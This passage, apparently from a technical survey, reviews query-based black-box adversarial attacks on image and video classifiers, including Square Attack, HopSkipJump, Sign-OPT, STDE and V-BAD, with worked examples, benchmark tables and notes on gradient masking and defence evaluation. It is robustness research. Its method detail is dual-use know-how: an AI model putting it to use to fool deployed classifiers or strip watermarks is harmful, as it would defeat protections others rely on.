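| Square Attack | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |

Bandits does better here than in its own paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in how its code selected correctly classified images. Among the attacks in the table, SignHunter comes closest to Square Attack in average queries but still needs 1.8 to 3 times as many. Square Attack's advantage is smaller in median queries. An attack that applies an evolution strategy to tiles had a median of 20 on Inception v3, slightly below Square Attack's 24, though it failed on 2.3% of images.

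A median of one query on VGG-16 means the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The attack did no searching on those images, so the result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity to stripes than of how well the squares work.

A bound of 0.05 also allows visible changes. At 4/255, less than a third of that bound, the changes are imperceptible, but the attack needs more queries. It averages 424 on VGG-16, 652 on ResNet-50 and 1,013 on Inception v3, where it fails on 5.4% of images.

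Under an l2 bound of 5, Square Attack had the lowest failure rate on all three networks, at 7.1% on Inception v3 and less than 1% on the other two. It averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3, more than SimBA-DCT's 651, but SimBA-DCT failed on more than a third of the images. On the images where Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 647.

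For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of all classes and falls as the target's probability rises. Progress was slow with the margin between the target's score and that of the highest-scoring other class, possibly because that other class keeps changing and squares that lower one class's score undo earlier reductions in another's. Under the l∞ bound, with random targets on Inception v3 and up to 100,000 queries, the attack succeeded on every image, with a median of 2,859 queries. The median for NES had been 11,550 at the same bound, although the two tests used different images and query limits.

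The l2 version was much weaker in targeted attacks. It failed on 33.5% of 200 images within 60,000 queries, while Bandits failed on 24.5% and SimBA-DCT on 25.5%. Square Attack's reputation for efficiency therefore comes mainly from its results in untargeted attacks and under the l∞ bound.

### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking can make a model look secure against PGD and finite-difference attacks such as NES, because both depend on the local slope of the loss. Square Attack compares the loss at two images that differ by up to 2ε in thousands of pixel values, so it is much less affected when the loss is flat or jagged close to either image.

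Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist l∞ attacks. Under an l2 bound, the network's gradients are known to be unreliable for PGD. The table gives the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
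|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, the network withstands PGD with 100 restarts on more than a third of the images, but it withstands one run of Square Attack on only 2.4%, even though Square Attack uses 10,000 queries per image and has no access to the network's internals. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so the higher figures in the column are overestimates.

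Avoiding local gradients isn't enough by itself, as SignHunter's result shows. Its l2 version changes every pixel value by the same amount, which can be at most 0.089 for a 28×28 image with an l2 bound of 2.5. Square Attack can concentrate most of the allowed change on a few strokes of the digit.

PGD had already broken two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, but only with up to 10,000 restarts. On the digit classifier with clean logit pairing, robust accuracy was 62.4% after one PGD run, 4.1% after 10,000 restarts, and 6.1% after a single run of Square Attack. Post-averaging, a randomised defence, seemed to keep 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD with a bound of 8/255, but Square Attack reduced that to 0.4%.

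Square Attack can also rival white-box attacks on robustly trained models, but with so many queries that only an evaluator would use it this way. On another digit classifier, trained with a method called TRADES, it lowered the best known estimate of robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%. This took up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or a million queries per image.

### AutoAttack and later evaluations

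Because of these results, Square Attack is also used to check defences. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of attacks that researchers can run without tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Most of the attacks rely on gradients, so the set includes Square Attack to catch models whose gradients are misleading. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it outperformed the white-box attacks in the set on all nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein evaluated.

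AutoAttack's single score can hide Square Attack's contribution. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, therefore ran Square Attack separately to check more directly for gradient masking. The defended model was more accurate against Square Attack than against AutoAttack, so this check gave no sign of masking. However, random cleaning can also hinder random search. If noise produces one unusually low loss, the attack stores it as the best so far and may then reject real improvements.

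*Purify++* (2023) describes Square Attack as a standard test for both purification and adversarial training. AutoAttack also remains in use. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that its defence improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.55% under PGD but by only 0.27% under AutoAttack, so a defence's apparent gain can depend heavily on the attack.

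Models trained to withstand AutoAttack also seem harder to fool with black-box attacks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet defences with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and found that even the most advanced had limited success against simple adversarially trained models. Square Attack's low query counts on undefended networks from before 2020 are therefore a poor guide to its performance on defended networks.

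The argument from sliding filters doesn't carry over directly to vision transformers, which cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a unit. After 1,000 queries, Square Attack's squares are 13 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, too small to cover a whole patch. This may not matter much, since successful attacks on convolutional networks usually end long before then, and squares should still help if neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Djilani and colleagues describe a study of medical pathology images that included Square Attack in tests of both transformers and convolutional networks.

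### From squares to blocks of video

On video, the attacker also has to decide how many frames each square covers. The simplest choice is to paint the same square on every frame. For a 32-frame clip at 224×224 pixels, the attacker then has to choose 150,528 signs, the same number as for a single image, instead of 4,816,896. If the classifier reacted to the pattern as an image network does, the attack would need no more queries than on an image.

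However, a fixed pattern can't use differences between frames. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to one pixel in the first of two frames and a slope of −2 in the second, as could happen when an object moves past. Changing that pixel equally in both frames leaves the loss unchanged, while lowering it by ε in the first and raising it by ε in the second reduces the loss by 4ε. A fixed pattern may also have little effect on the parts of a network that respond to motion.

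Alternatively, a block could cover a square for a few frames. With eight-frame blocks on a fixed schedule, the clip would have four times as many signs as an image, but the attack could use different patterns at different times.

For networks such as C3D, whose filters extend through time, the argument for squares applies to cubes, because a cube contains more three-dimensional filter positions than any other box of equal volume. If $p$ again starts at 0.05, the block should contain about 80,000 pixel positions. A cube of that volume would have a side of 43, but the clip has only 32 frames, so the block covers all of them and measures 50×50 pixels, the same as a square held over the whole clip. The block still covers every frame after $p$ is first halved. The second halving gives a cube with a side of 27, and the last gives one with a side of about 7. By this reasoning, an attacker could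 start with squares held over every frame and move to shorter blocks as the search narrows. The reasoning doesn't apply to networks that process each frame separately, and no direct test of held squares against short blocks on an action classifier seems to have been published.

Researchers have run Square Attack on video, but the published results leave that choice open. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used it against detectors that look for an invisible watermark in AI-generated clips. It extended the attack by combining the detector's results across frames into one score, which the attack tried to lower or raise. With enough queries, black-box attacks could remove watermarks, but the detectors resisted attempts to forge one. Several of these detectors decode each frame separately, so the test provides little evidence about classifiers that depend on motion.

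*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the usual task. It covers 14 attacks, including Square Attack, and 30 video classifiers, from C3D to transformers such as TimeSformer and Video Swin. It uses 100 clips from Kinetics-400 and allows black-box attacks 200 iterations, a fiftieth of the budget in the ImageNet tests. The main table averages each model's results over attacks, so it gives no separate success rate for Square Attack. The mean number of iterations per model is between 11 and 20, which suggests that white-box attacks, limited to 20 iterations, dominate those averages. The averages therefore don't show how well random search works on video transformers.

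Evaluations of video defences don't always include a query-based attack. *VideoPure* (2025), which cleans clips with a diffusion model, used a transfer attack for its main black-box test, on the grounds that a true black-box attacker gets no information from the target. A transfer attack can't replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking, because the attacker never learns how the target responds.

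The attack most similar to Square Attack with results on action classifiers is Cube-Evo, which Ramesh Babu and colleagues describe as combining cube-shaped tiles with an evolutionary random search. Zhan, Fu and colleagues (2023) based it on the observation that video networks are sensitive to the shape of a perturbation and to high-frequency patterns, which recalls Square Attack's squares and stripes. They tested it on UCF-101 and on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures. GEO-TRAP, an earlier video attack that limits its search to simple geometric transformations, needed on average 1.6 times as many queries in untargeted attacks and 2.9 times as many in targeted ones. Cube-Evo's success rate was also 13% higher on average.

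Those ratios suggest that random search over blocks can compete with gradient estimation on video, but they are ratios between complete attacks, so the effect of the cubes can't be separated from that of the search method. The comparison by Ramesh Babu and colleagues includes neither Cube-Evo nor Square Attack, so it doesn't independently test the advantage that Zhan and colleagues report.

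## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, but it still needs scores. Most small changes to an image have no visible effect if the attacker sees only the label. On the four-pixel image, raising or lowering pixel $a$ by ZOO's 0.0001 gives a loss of 0.3002 or 0.2998. Both are above zero, so the label stays the same and a finite difference computed from labels is zero. This is also true for every other pixel.

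The predicted label is a step function of the image, constant except at the decision boundary, where it jumps from one class to another. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) show in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the loss Carlini and Wagner used also becomes a step function when it is computed from labels alone.

The label-only version of NES builds a score from the labels of many noisy copies of an image. The four attacks below work at the decision boundary instead. They start from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants, however different it looks from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping that label. The starting image can be random noise in an untargeted attack and a photograph of the target class in a targeted one.

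### The Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and describe it as the first effective label-only attack on networks of ImageNet size. Each step moves the image in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the new image if the model still labels it wrongly, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

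The attack adjusts the lengths of both moves as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should produce images that are still misclassified. The attack shortens these moves if far fewer do, and lengthens them if half or more do. It adjusts the move towards the original in a similar way, based on how often that move succeeds, and stops when that move has shrunk to almost nothing.

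On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Cheng, Le and colleagues object that Carlini and Wagner's attack was run with a single value of its constant $c$ instead of searching for the best value for each image. DeepFool, another white-box attack, had a smaller median change than both, at 0.75 × 10⁻⁷.

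The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to get this close, across 20 images. Far fewer queries are enough if the change only has to be hard to see. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the image clearly looked like a tiger cat, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

Gradient masking does little to stop an attack that doesn't use gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network so confident that its gradients vanish. A one-step gradient attack failed completely on a distilled digit classifier, but the Boundary Attack's median squared change to the image rose only from 0.0036 without distillation to 0.0042 with it. The researchers also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the top name returned.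 These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise. The researchers show ten examples but report no success rate or query count.

### OPT: the distance to the boundary

The random walk learns little from a rejected step. OPT, the attack by Cheng, Le and colleagues, gives the attacker a number to minimise again. For an original image $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$ and a direction θ, it measures how far the image has to move before the label changes:

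$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\ f\Big(x_0+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\neq y_0\Big\},$$

where $f$ now stands for the label the model returns. Turning θ slightly usually changes this distance only slightly, although the label itself changes in jumps. OPT can therefore estimate the gradient of $g$ from random directions, much as NES does for an ordinary loss, and turn θ towards a shorter distance. It averages over 20 random directions per step.

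The method doesn't need the model to be differentiable. Cheng, Le and colleagues also used it against boosted decision trees, which have no gradient, and found small adversarial changes within about 30,000 queries.

OPT's drawback is that each value of $g$ takes a whole series of queries. Take the four-pixel image, with $a$ = 0.3, $b$ = 0.5, $c$ = 0.4 and $d$ = 0.5, and the direction that lowers $a$ and raises $b$ equally. After moving a distance λ, the loss is 0.3 − 2.121λ, so the boundary is at about 0.1414. The attacker can't see the loss and knows only that a distance of 0.4 gives a wrong label. A binary search tests the midpoint of the remaining interval each time:

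| Query | Distance tried | Loss (hidden) | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.124 | wrong | 0 and 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.088 | correct | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.018 | wrong | 0.1 and 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.035 | correct | 0.125 and 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.1375 | 0.008 | correct | 0.1375 and 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.14375 | −0.005 | wrong | 0.1375 and 0.14375 |

Each query halves the interval, so 16 queries locate the boundary to within 0.00001. The attacker needs about that much precision to measure the effect of a slight turn. OPT sets the size of the turn to 0.005. Turning the direction by that much so that it also lowers $c$ moves the boundary by only 0.00016, from 0.14142 to 0.14126.

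For such a small turn, OPT starts the search at the old distance. The label there is now wrong, so the boundary is closer than before. A second query at a distance 1% shorter gives the correct label, and eight more queries, each halving the gap, narrow it to less than 0.00001. The search therefore takes ten queries for one direction and about 200 for all twenty, before the attack has changed θ.

### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

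The first of those ten queries already shows that turning towards a lower $c$ helps. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses only that query. For each random direction $u$, it turns θ slightly towards $u$ and queries the model at the old distance. The label is wrong if the boundary is now closer and correct if it is farther away. Sign-OPT multiplies each $u$ by −1 for a wrong label or +1 for a correct one, adds up the results, and turns θ against the total. Each step uses 200 directions, followed by a line search for the step size and a binary search for the new distance.

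With Sign-OPT, the attacker learns only whether each direction helps, not how much. For Gaussian directions, this lowers the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient by about a fifth. But if OPT uses ten queries per direction, Sign-OPT can try ten times as many directions with the same number of queries. By the square-root rule for random directions, its estimate has about two and a half times the cosine of OPT's.

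The number of directions affected how quickly the attack converged but not the final distortion. A more elaborate version, which looks for the shortest vector that agrees with every measured sign, performed about the same as the simple sum.

### HopSkipJump: a normal from labels

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) moves along the boundary, like the Boundary Attack, but uses rejected patterns as well as accepted ones. At a point on the boundary, adding a tiny random pattern gives a wrong label about half the time. The attack adds together the patterns that give a wrong label, subtracts those that give a correct one, and averages the result to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the wrong class.

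The search in the table ends near the boundary point (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5). Adding a small multiple of (1, 1, −1, 1) there gives the correct label, and adding one of (−1, 1, −1, −1) gives a wrong one. The estimate is therefore proportional to (−1, 0, 0, −1). It correctly lowers $a$ but does not yet show which way to change $b$ or $c$. The second pattern changes the loss seven times as fast as the first. NES would have weighted it more heavily for that reason, but with labels alone the two patterns count equally.

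Each round of HopSkipJump goes as follows:

1. A binary search between the current adversarial image and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The attack adds random patterns to this point and estimates the normal from the labels. It uses 100 patterns in the first round and 100√t in round $t$.
3. It jumps along the normal into the wrong class, halving the jump until the label is wrong.

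The next binary search then usually ends closer to the original. In the four-pixel example, the first boundary point is 0.1414 from the original, and the nearest possible one is 0.1309 away.

Because the binary search always stops just inside the wrong class, slightly more than half of the patterns give a wrong label. HopSkipJump subtracts the average outcome before combining the patterns, which makes the estimate less noisy.

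The attack uses most of its queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. On a 224×224 colour image, the l2 version needs 26 halvings per search to reach its published precision, at one query each, while estimating the normal takes at least 100 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries is enough for about five rounds. For the 32-frame video clip, the search would need only 34 halvings, but estimating the normal as accurately would take 32 times as many patterns.

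The binary search also needs a sharp boundary. One defence classifies many randomly shifted copies of each input and takes a majority vote, which makes labels near the boundary unpredictable. The attack was unstable against this defence until Chen, Jordan and Wainwright made the search coarser. They suggest that a defender could also limit queries near the boundary, or add an "unknown" class for inputs the model is unsure about.

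Later work improves individual steps. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, point out that if the boundary is locally flat and the jump has a fixed length, the best place to land is where a line from the original image is tangent to the sphere of possible landing points, rather than straight along the normal. *ADBA* (2024) tries to save queries on the binary search. It compares two directions at an approximate boundary distance to decide which is better, without locating either boundary precisely.

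### Distortion at a given number of queries

Researchers usually compare score-based attacks by the number of queries they need within a fixed perturbation bound. The four label-only attacks start from an image that already has a wrong label, so their success rate is 100% from the start, and they are compared by how close they bring that image to the original. The attacker can stop at any time, so papers report the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries.

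The table shows the l2 length of the change that untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 make to an image. Each test used 100 ImageNet images. The last column is for the attack that the paper in that row introduced, unless that attack is OPT.

| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | about 125,000 | 5.98 | 4.71 | – |
| OPT | about 250,000 | 3.77 | 3.11 | – |
| Sign-OPT | 4,000 | 209.63 | 83.85 | 23.19 |
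| Sign-OPT | 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | 2.99 |
| Sign-OPT | 160,000 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 1.21 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| HopSkipJump | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump clearly improve on the older attacks. Sign-OPT needed 30,000 queries to get below 3.0, and Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that the others needed more than 200,000. OPT's advantage over the Boundary Attack is less certain. It is modest in OPT's own test, nearly disappears in the Sign-OPT test after 30,000 queries, and reverses in the HopSkipJump test after 20,000.

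The distances are safest to compare within one test, because the OPT figures are averages and the HopSkipJump figures are medians. The Sign-OPT paper labels its figures as averages but discusses them as medians. Half of its images had distances below 3.0 after 30,000 queries, which fits 2.99 being a median. The distance of 209.63 is also larger than the distance between most photographs and pure random noise when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that test may have used another scale.

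The Sign-OPT paper compares the two newer attacks directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and finds them similar. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, while Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change. Both do better on small images. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT reduced the change to 0.26 after 4,000 queries, compared with 0.77 for OPT and 3.12 for the Boundary Attack. On a different CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.07 for OPT and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

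Targeted attacks still need many queries. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median targeted perturbation had a length of 10.95, thirteen times the median for untargeted attacks. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class sometimes traps the attack in a poor region.

Fixing a distance as well as a number of queries converts these results back into success rates. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial images were within an l∞ distance of 8/255 after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median l∞ distance after 1,000 queries was 0.057. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries to fool the same type of network within a distance of 0.05. The tests used different images, but they suggest that an untargeted attack on a typical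 image needs roughly a hundred times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

### A label-only patch attack on video

One way to attack a video model is to run OPT or Sign-OPT on a few selected frames. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that doesn't estimate gradients, called spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE). It covers parts of some frames with visible rectangles and tries to minimize the covered area.

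STDE copies the contents of each rectangle from the same place in another video, so it doesn't have to search over colours. In a targeted attack, the other video has to show the target class. Each candidate specifies whether each frame gets a rectangle and the positions of two of the rectangle's corners. For a 16-frame clip, that is 16 yes-or-no entries and 64 coordinates, far fewer unknowns than the clip has pixel values.

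The attack starts with 15 random candidates that already fool the model and rates each by its patch area, with a bonus for rectangles that overlap from frame to frame. A candidate that doesn't fool the model gets an infinitely bad rating. As in OPT, the attacker can minimize this rating even though the model returns only a label.

To make a new candidate, STDE takes the best one, $P_{\text{best}}$, and two random others, $P_i$ and $P_j$. It combines their coordinates as

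$$P_{\text{new}}=P_{\text{best}}+\gamma\,(P_i-P_j),$$

with γ set to 1. If the left edge of a rectangle is at 40 in the best candidate and at 30 and 25 in the others, the new edge is at 45. Differences between candidates set the size of the changes, so the changes tend to become smaller as the candidates grow alike.

A frame keeps its rectangle only if the best candidate and at least one of the other two have one there. Suppose the best candidate has rectangles in frames 1, 2 and 4, and the others have them in frames 1 and 3 and in frames 3 and 4. The new candidate then has rectangles in frames 1 and 4. This rule can remove frames but never add them, so STDE also switches one random frame on or off, or two in a targeted attack. It also shifts the coordinates at random by up to one pixel. STDE then tests the result with one query and, if its rating is better, uses it to replace the worst of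 the 15 candidates.

### How much of the advantage comes from the search

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested C3D and two other video networks, Non-local (NL) and TPN, on one clip per class from UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and targeted attacks up to 50,000. The baselines were four attacks designed to use scores, but here they received only labels. TPA and BSCA place patches by reinforcement learning, Patch-RS uses random search, and AdvW evolves a watermark. They also tested BSCA with scores. Each table cell gives the success rate, the share of the video covered and the average number of queries.

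| Attack | C3D, UCF-101, untargeted | C3D, UCF-101, targeted | NL, Kinetics-400, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | 56.4%; 4.98%; 5,853 | 82.1%; 25.0%; 16,485 | 51.6%; 18.75%; 27,729 |
| Patch-RS | 26.7%; 5.90%; 6,567 | 4.0%; 25.0%; 47,811 | 1.0%; 18.0%; 49,604 |
| AdvW | 9.9%; 4.59%; 9,090 | – | – |
| BSCA, labels only | 59.4%; 6.31%; 4,821 | – | – |
| BSCA, with scores | 70.9%; 6.93%; 4,222 | – | – |
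| STDE | 100%; 4.06%; 2,600 | 100%; 18.7%; 2,700 | 100%; 7.02%; 3,751 |

STDE had a 100% success rate on all three networks and both datasets. In untargeted attacks, it covered between 0.7% and 6.1% of the video and averaged 1,800 to 2,798 queries. In targeted attacks, it covered 7% to 26% and averaged 2,700 to 8,310 queries.

STDE starts only from candidates that already fool the model, which makes its 100% success rate less impressive. The covered area is a better measure, and STDE's is smaller than the baselines' in all three columns. But the baselines were designed to use scores, so they perform poorly partly because they see only the predicted label.

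In a fairer test, STDE used the same kind of patch as BSCA, white text styled like the viewer comments that scroll across some online videos. The patches covered almost equal areas, at 6.28% and 6.31%. STDE's success rate fell to 65.3%, compared with 59.4% for BSCA, but STDE needed an average of only 1,229 queries, compared with 4,821 for BSCA. The search method therefore seems to save many queries, while most of the difference in success rate comes from what the patches contain and how the attack starts.

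Choosing frames helped most in targeted attacks. Against the NL model on Kinetics-400, it reduced the covered area from 18.4% to 7.0% and took slightly fewer queries. In untargeted attacks on UCF-101, it made little difference against C3D and slightly increased the covered area against TPN.

The targeted results should also be interpreted differently from those of attacks that make small pixel changes. On C3D with Kinetics-400, footage of the target class covered 26% of the video on average. Predicting the activity in that footage is a less obvious mistake than predicting a class that does not appear in the input.

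Another label-only attack on video besides STDE, cited in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024), makes sparse changes. Newer examples are hard to find, and one recent video attack, *FeatureFool* (2025), uses no queries.

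## V-BAD: the first query-based attack on video models

Jiang and colleagues published V-BAD in 2019, four years before STDE. It changes every frame slightly, whereas STDE covers parts of some frames. It needs the model's score for the top class but no other scores. V-BAD takes its directions from ordinary image networks, which serve as surrogates, instead of drawing them at random as NES does. It then queries the video model to learn which parts of each suggested change to follow and which to reverse.

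### One step of the attack

An untargeted attack starts from the original clip and repeats these steps:

1. The attacker passes each frame through an image network trained on ImageNet and reads the output of one of its inner layers. The attacker then computes which way to change each pixel value to bring this output closer to the one that random noise produces. Only the sign matters, so the result is a pattern of +1s and −1s as large as the clip.
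2. The attacker cuts each frame into an 8×8 grid. The signs inside each of the 64 patches form one search direction.
3. NES estimates a weight for each patch, which measures how the target's loss responds to the pattern there. It tries 24 random combinations of patch weights and their opposites, which takes 48 queries.
4. The attacker multiplies the pattern in each patch by its estimated weight.
5. The attacker takes a PGD step with the result and clips the clip's pixel values to the perturbation bound.

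Jiang and colleagues call the pattern from the image network a "tentative perturbation" and call the weighting "rectification". In their main tests, they averaged the patterns from three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169. They also ignored a random selection of the layer's outputs at each step so that the pattern would vary. Without this variation, an attack could get stuck on a clip for which the image networks produce very poor patterns.

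In symbols, let $u^{(m)}$ be the pattern in patch $m$, scaled to length 1 and set to zero everywhere else. With $M$ patches and estimated weights $\hat v_m$, the step is

$$\hat g=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat v_m\,u^{(m)},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat g)\big).$$

The weights start from zero at every step, so V-BAD does not carry an estimate forward as Bandits does.

### 2,048 weights

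A 32-frame clip has 32 × 64 = 2,048 patches, so NES has to estimate 2,048 weights instead of 4,816,896 slopes. The Kinetics-400 clips that Jiang and colleagues used have 64 frames and therefore 4,096 patches.

Because the PGD step uses only signs, the attack can only follow or reverse the image network's pattern within each patch. The pattern can have the wrong sign throughout a patch without harming the attack, as long as it correctly separates the pixels that should move in one direction from those that should move in the other.

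In the four-pixel image, let each row be a patch, and suppose the image network produces the pattern (−1, 1, 1, 1). The true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, 0). The cosine between the two is −0.55, so the pattern points largely the wrong way. An attacker who used it in place of the gradient would increase the loss by 2.5ε.

V-BAD measures the two rows separately. The slope along the top row's pattern is −3/√2, or about −2.12, and the slope along the bottom row's is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Multiplying each pattern by its slope gives (1.5, −1.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the gradient. A sign step now lowers $a$, raises $b$ and lowers $c$ and $d$, which reduces the loss by the full 3.5ε. Bandits, with the same two rows as tiles, could reduce it by at most 1.5ε, because $a$ and $b$ share a tile and have to move the same way.

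### What the projection proof covers

Jiang and colleagues prove that V-BAD estimates the part of the gradient that lies along its patch directions. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a patch's weight, starting from zero, is the slope along that patch's direction:

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial v_m}L\Big(x+\sum_{j}v_j u^{(j)}\Big)\right|_{v=0}=u^{(m)}\cdot\nabla L(x).$$

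Patches don't overlap, so their directions are all at right angles to each other. Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives the projection of the gradient onto the space these directions span. No other combination of the directions is closer to the gradient. If every pixel value were its own patch, the projection would equal the gradient.

The proof assumes exact weights, whereas V-BAD estimates 2,048 of them from 24 random directions. It also doesn't show that the projection is long enough to be useful. If ρ is the cosine between the gradient and its projection, a theorem by Cheng and colleagues on random directions within a smaller space implies that an estimate from $n$ directions has a cosine of about

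$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{M+n-1}}$$

with the gradient. With patterns and patches chosen blindly, ρ² would be about $M/d$, the share of the clip's dimensions that the patches span. The $M$ then nearly cancels, which leaves the usual $\sqrt{n/d}$ for pixel-wise NES. So reducing 4.8 million unknowns to 2,048 gains nothing by itself, and V-BAD can beat pixel-wise NES only if its patterns contain more of the gradient than random ones would.

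### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack works much like the partial-information version of NES. It starts from a clip of the target class and gradually shrinks the allowed distance to the original clip. Step 1 uses the frames of a target-class clip instead of noise.

The bound starts at 1, so the first video can differ from the original in any way. After each estimate, V-BAD takes a step and clips the result to a slightly tighter bound. If the target class no longer ranks first, it tries the same step with the old bound. If that fails too, it discards the step and makes a new estimate. It halves the step size when more than half of the attempts fail to keep the target class first, and shrinks the bound more slowly after 100 failures to tighten it.

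NES also has to handle queries that return no score for the target class. V-BAD ranks the losses within each estimate and uses the ranks instead of the raw values, so it can put such a query last without a score. It also makes its test changes a thousand times smaller in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, so that fewer queries return no score for the target class.

### Results on UCF-101

Jiang and colleagues attacked I3D and CNN+LSTM, using one clip from each of the 101 classes. They set ε to 0.05 and allowed 300,000 queries per clip, enough for 6,250 steps.

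The paper compares V-BAD with two baselines based on image attacks. P-BAD is pixel-wise NES, in which each pixel value has its own weight. SR-BAD divides the pixel values into random groups and changes all the values in a group equally. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | I3D, untargeted | I3D, targeted | CNN+LSTM, untargeted | CNN+LSTM, targeted |
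|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-BAD | 98.0%; 5,143 | 96.0%; 67,909 | 100%; 8,674 | 45.5%; 147,322 |
| P-BAD | 98.0%; 11,571 | 96.0%; 104,986 | 100%; 12,628 | 60.4%; 159,723 |
| V-BAD | 100%; 3,642 | 98.0%; 60,687 | 100%; 784 | 93.1%; 84,294 |

V-BAD has the best result in every column, but its margins vary widely. In targeted attacks on I3D, it needs only 11% fewer queries than SR-BAD, and its higher success rate comes from two clips. In untargeted attacks on CNN+LSTM, it needs less than a tenth as many queries as either baseline. The 784 queries amount to about 16 steps, and on HMDB-51 the average was 197 queries, or about four steps.

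CNN+LSTM is an unusually easy target for V-BAD. Its image network is a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, a deeper version of one of the three networks that supply the patterns. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this similarity makes the patterns transfer better. An attacker who didn't know the target's architecture might not have such a similar network. I3D uses three-dimensional filters, so it is a better test of whether image networks help against video models in general.

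The two models also differ in accuracy, and researchers disagree about how accuracy affects robustness. Jiang and colleagues suggest that CNN+LSTM resists targeted attacks better because it is less accurate. In *Motion-Excited Sampler*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that models that took more queries to fool were often more accurate, and concluded that accurate models are likely to be more robust. Neither conclusion is secure, because each group tested only two architectures.

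### Which parts of the attack help

Jiang and colleagues tested each part of V-BAD on 20 classes of UCF-101. They varied one part at a time and otherwise used patterns from three image networks, an 8×8 grid and NES.

| Part varied | Choice | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Static | 70% | 51,786 |
| Pattern | Random | 95% | 107,499 |
| Pattern | One image network | 100% | 57,361 |
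| Pattern | Three image networks | 100% | 49,797 |
| Patches | Random groups | 100% | 77,881 |
| Patches | 8×8 grid | 100% | 49,797 |
| Estimator | Finite differences | 70% | 61,585 |
| Estimator | NES | 100% | 49,797 |

Using a single image network instead of random patterns nearly halves the number of queries. Using three networks reduces it by another 13%, but with 20 clips that difference could easily be due to chance.

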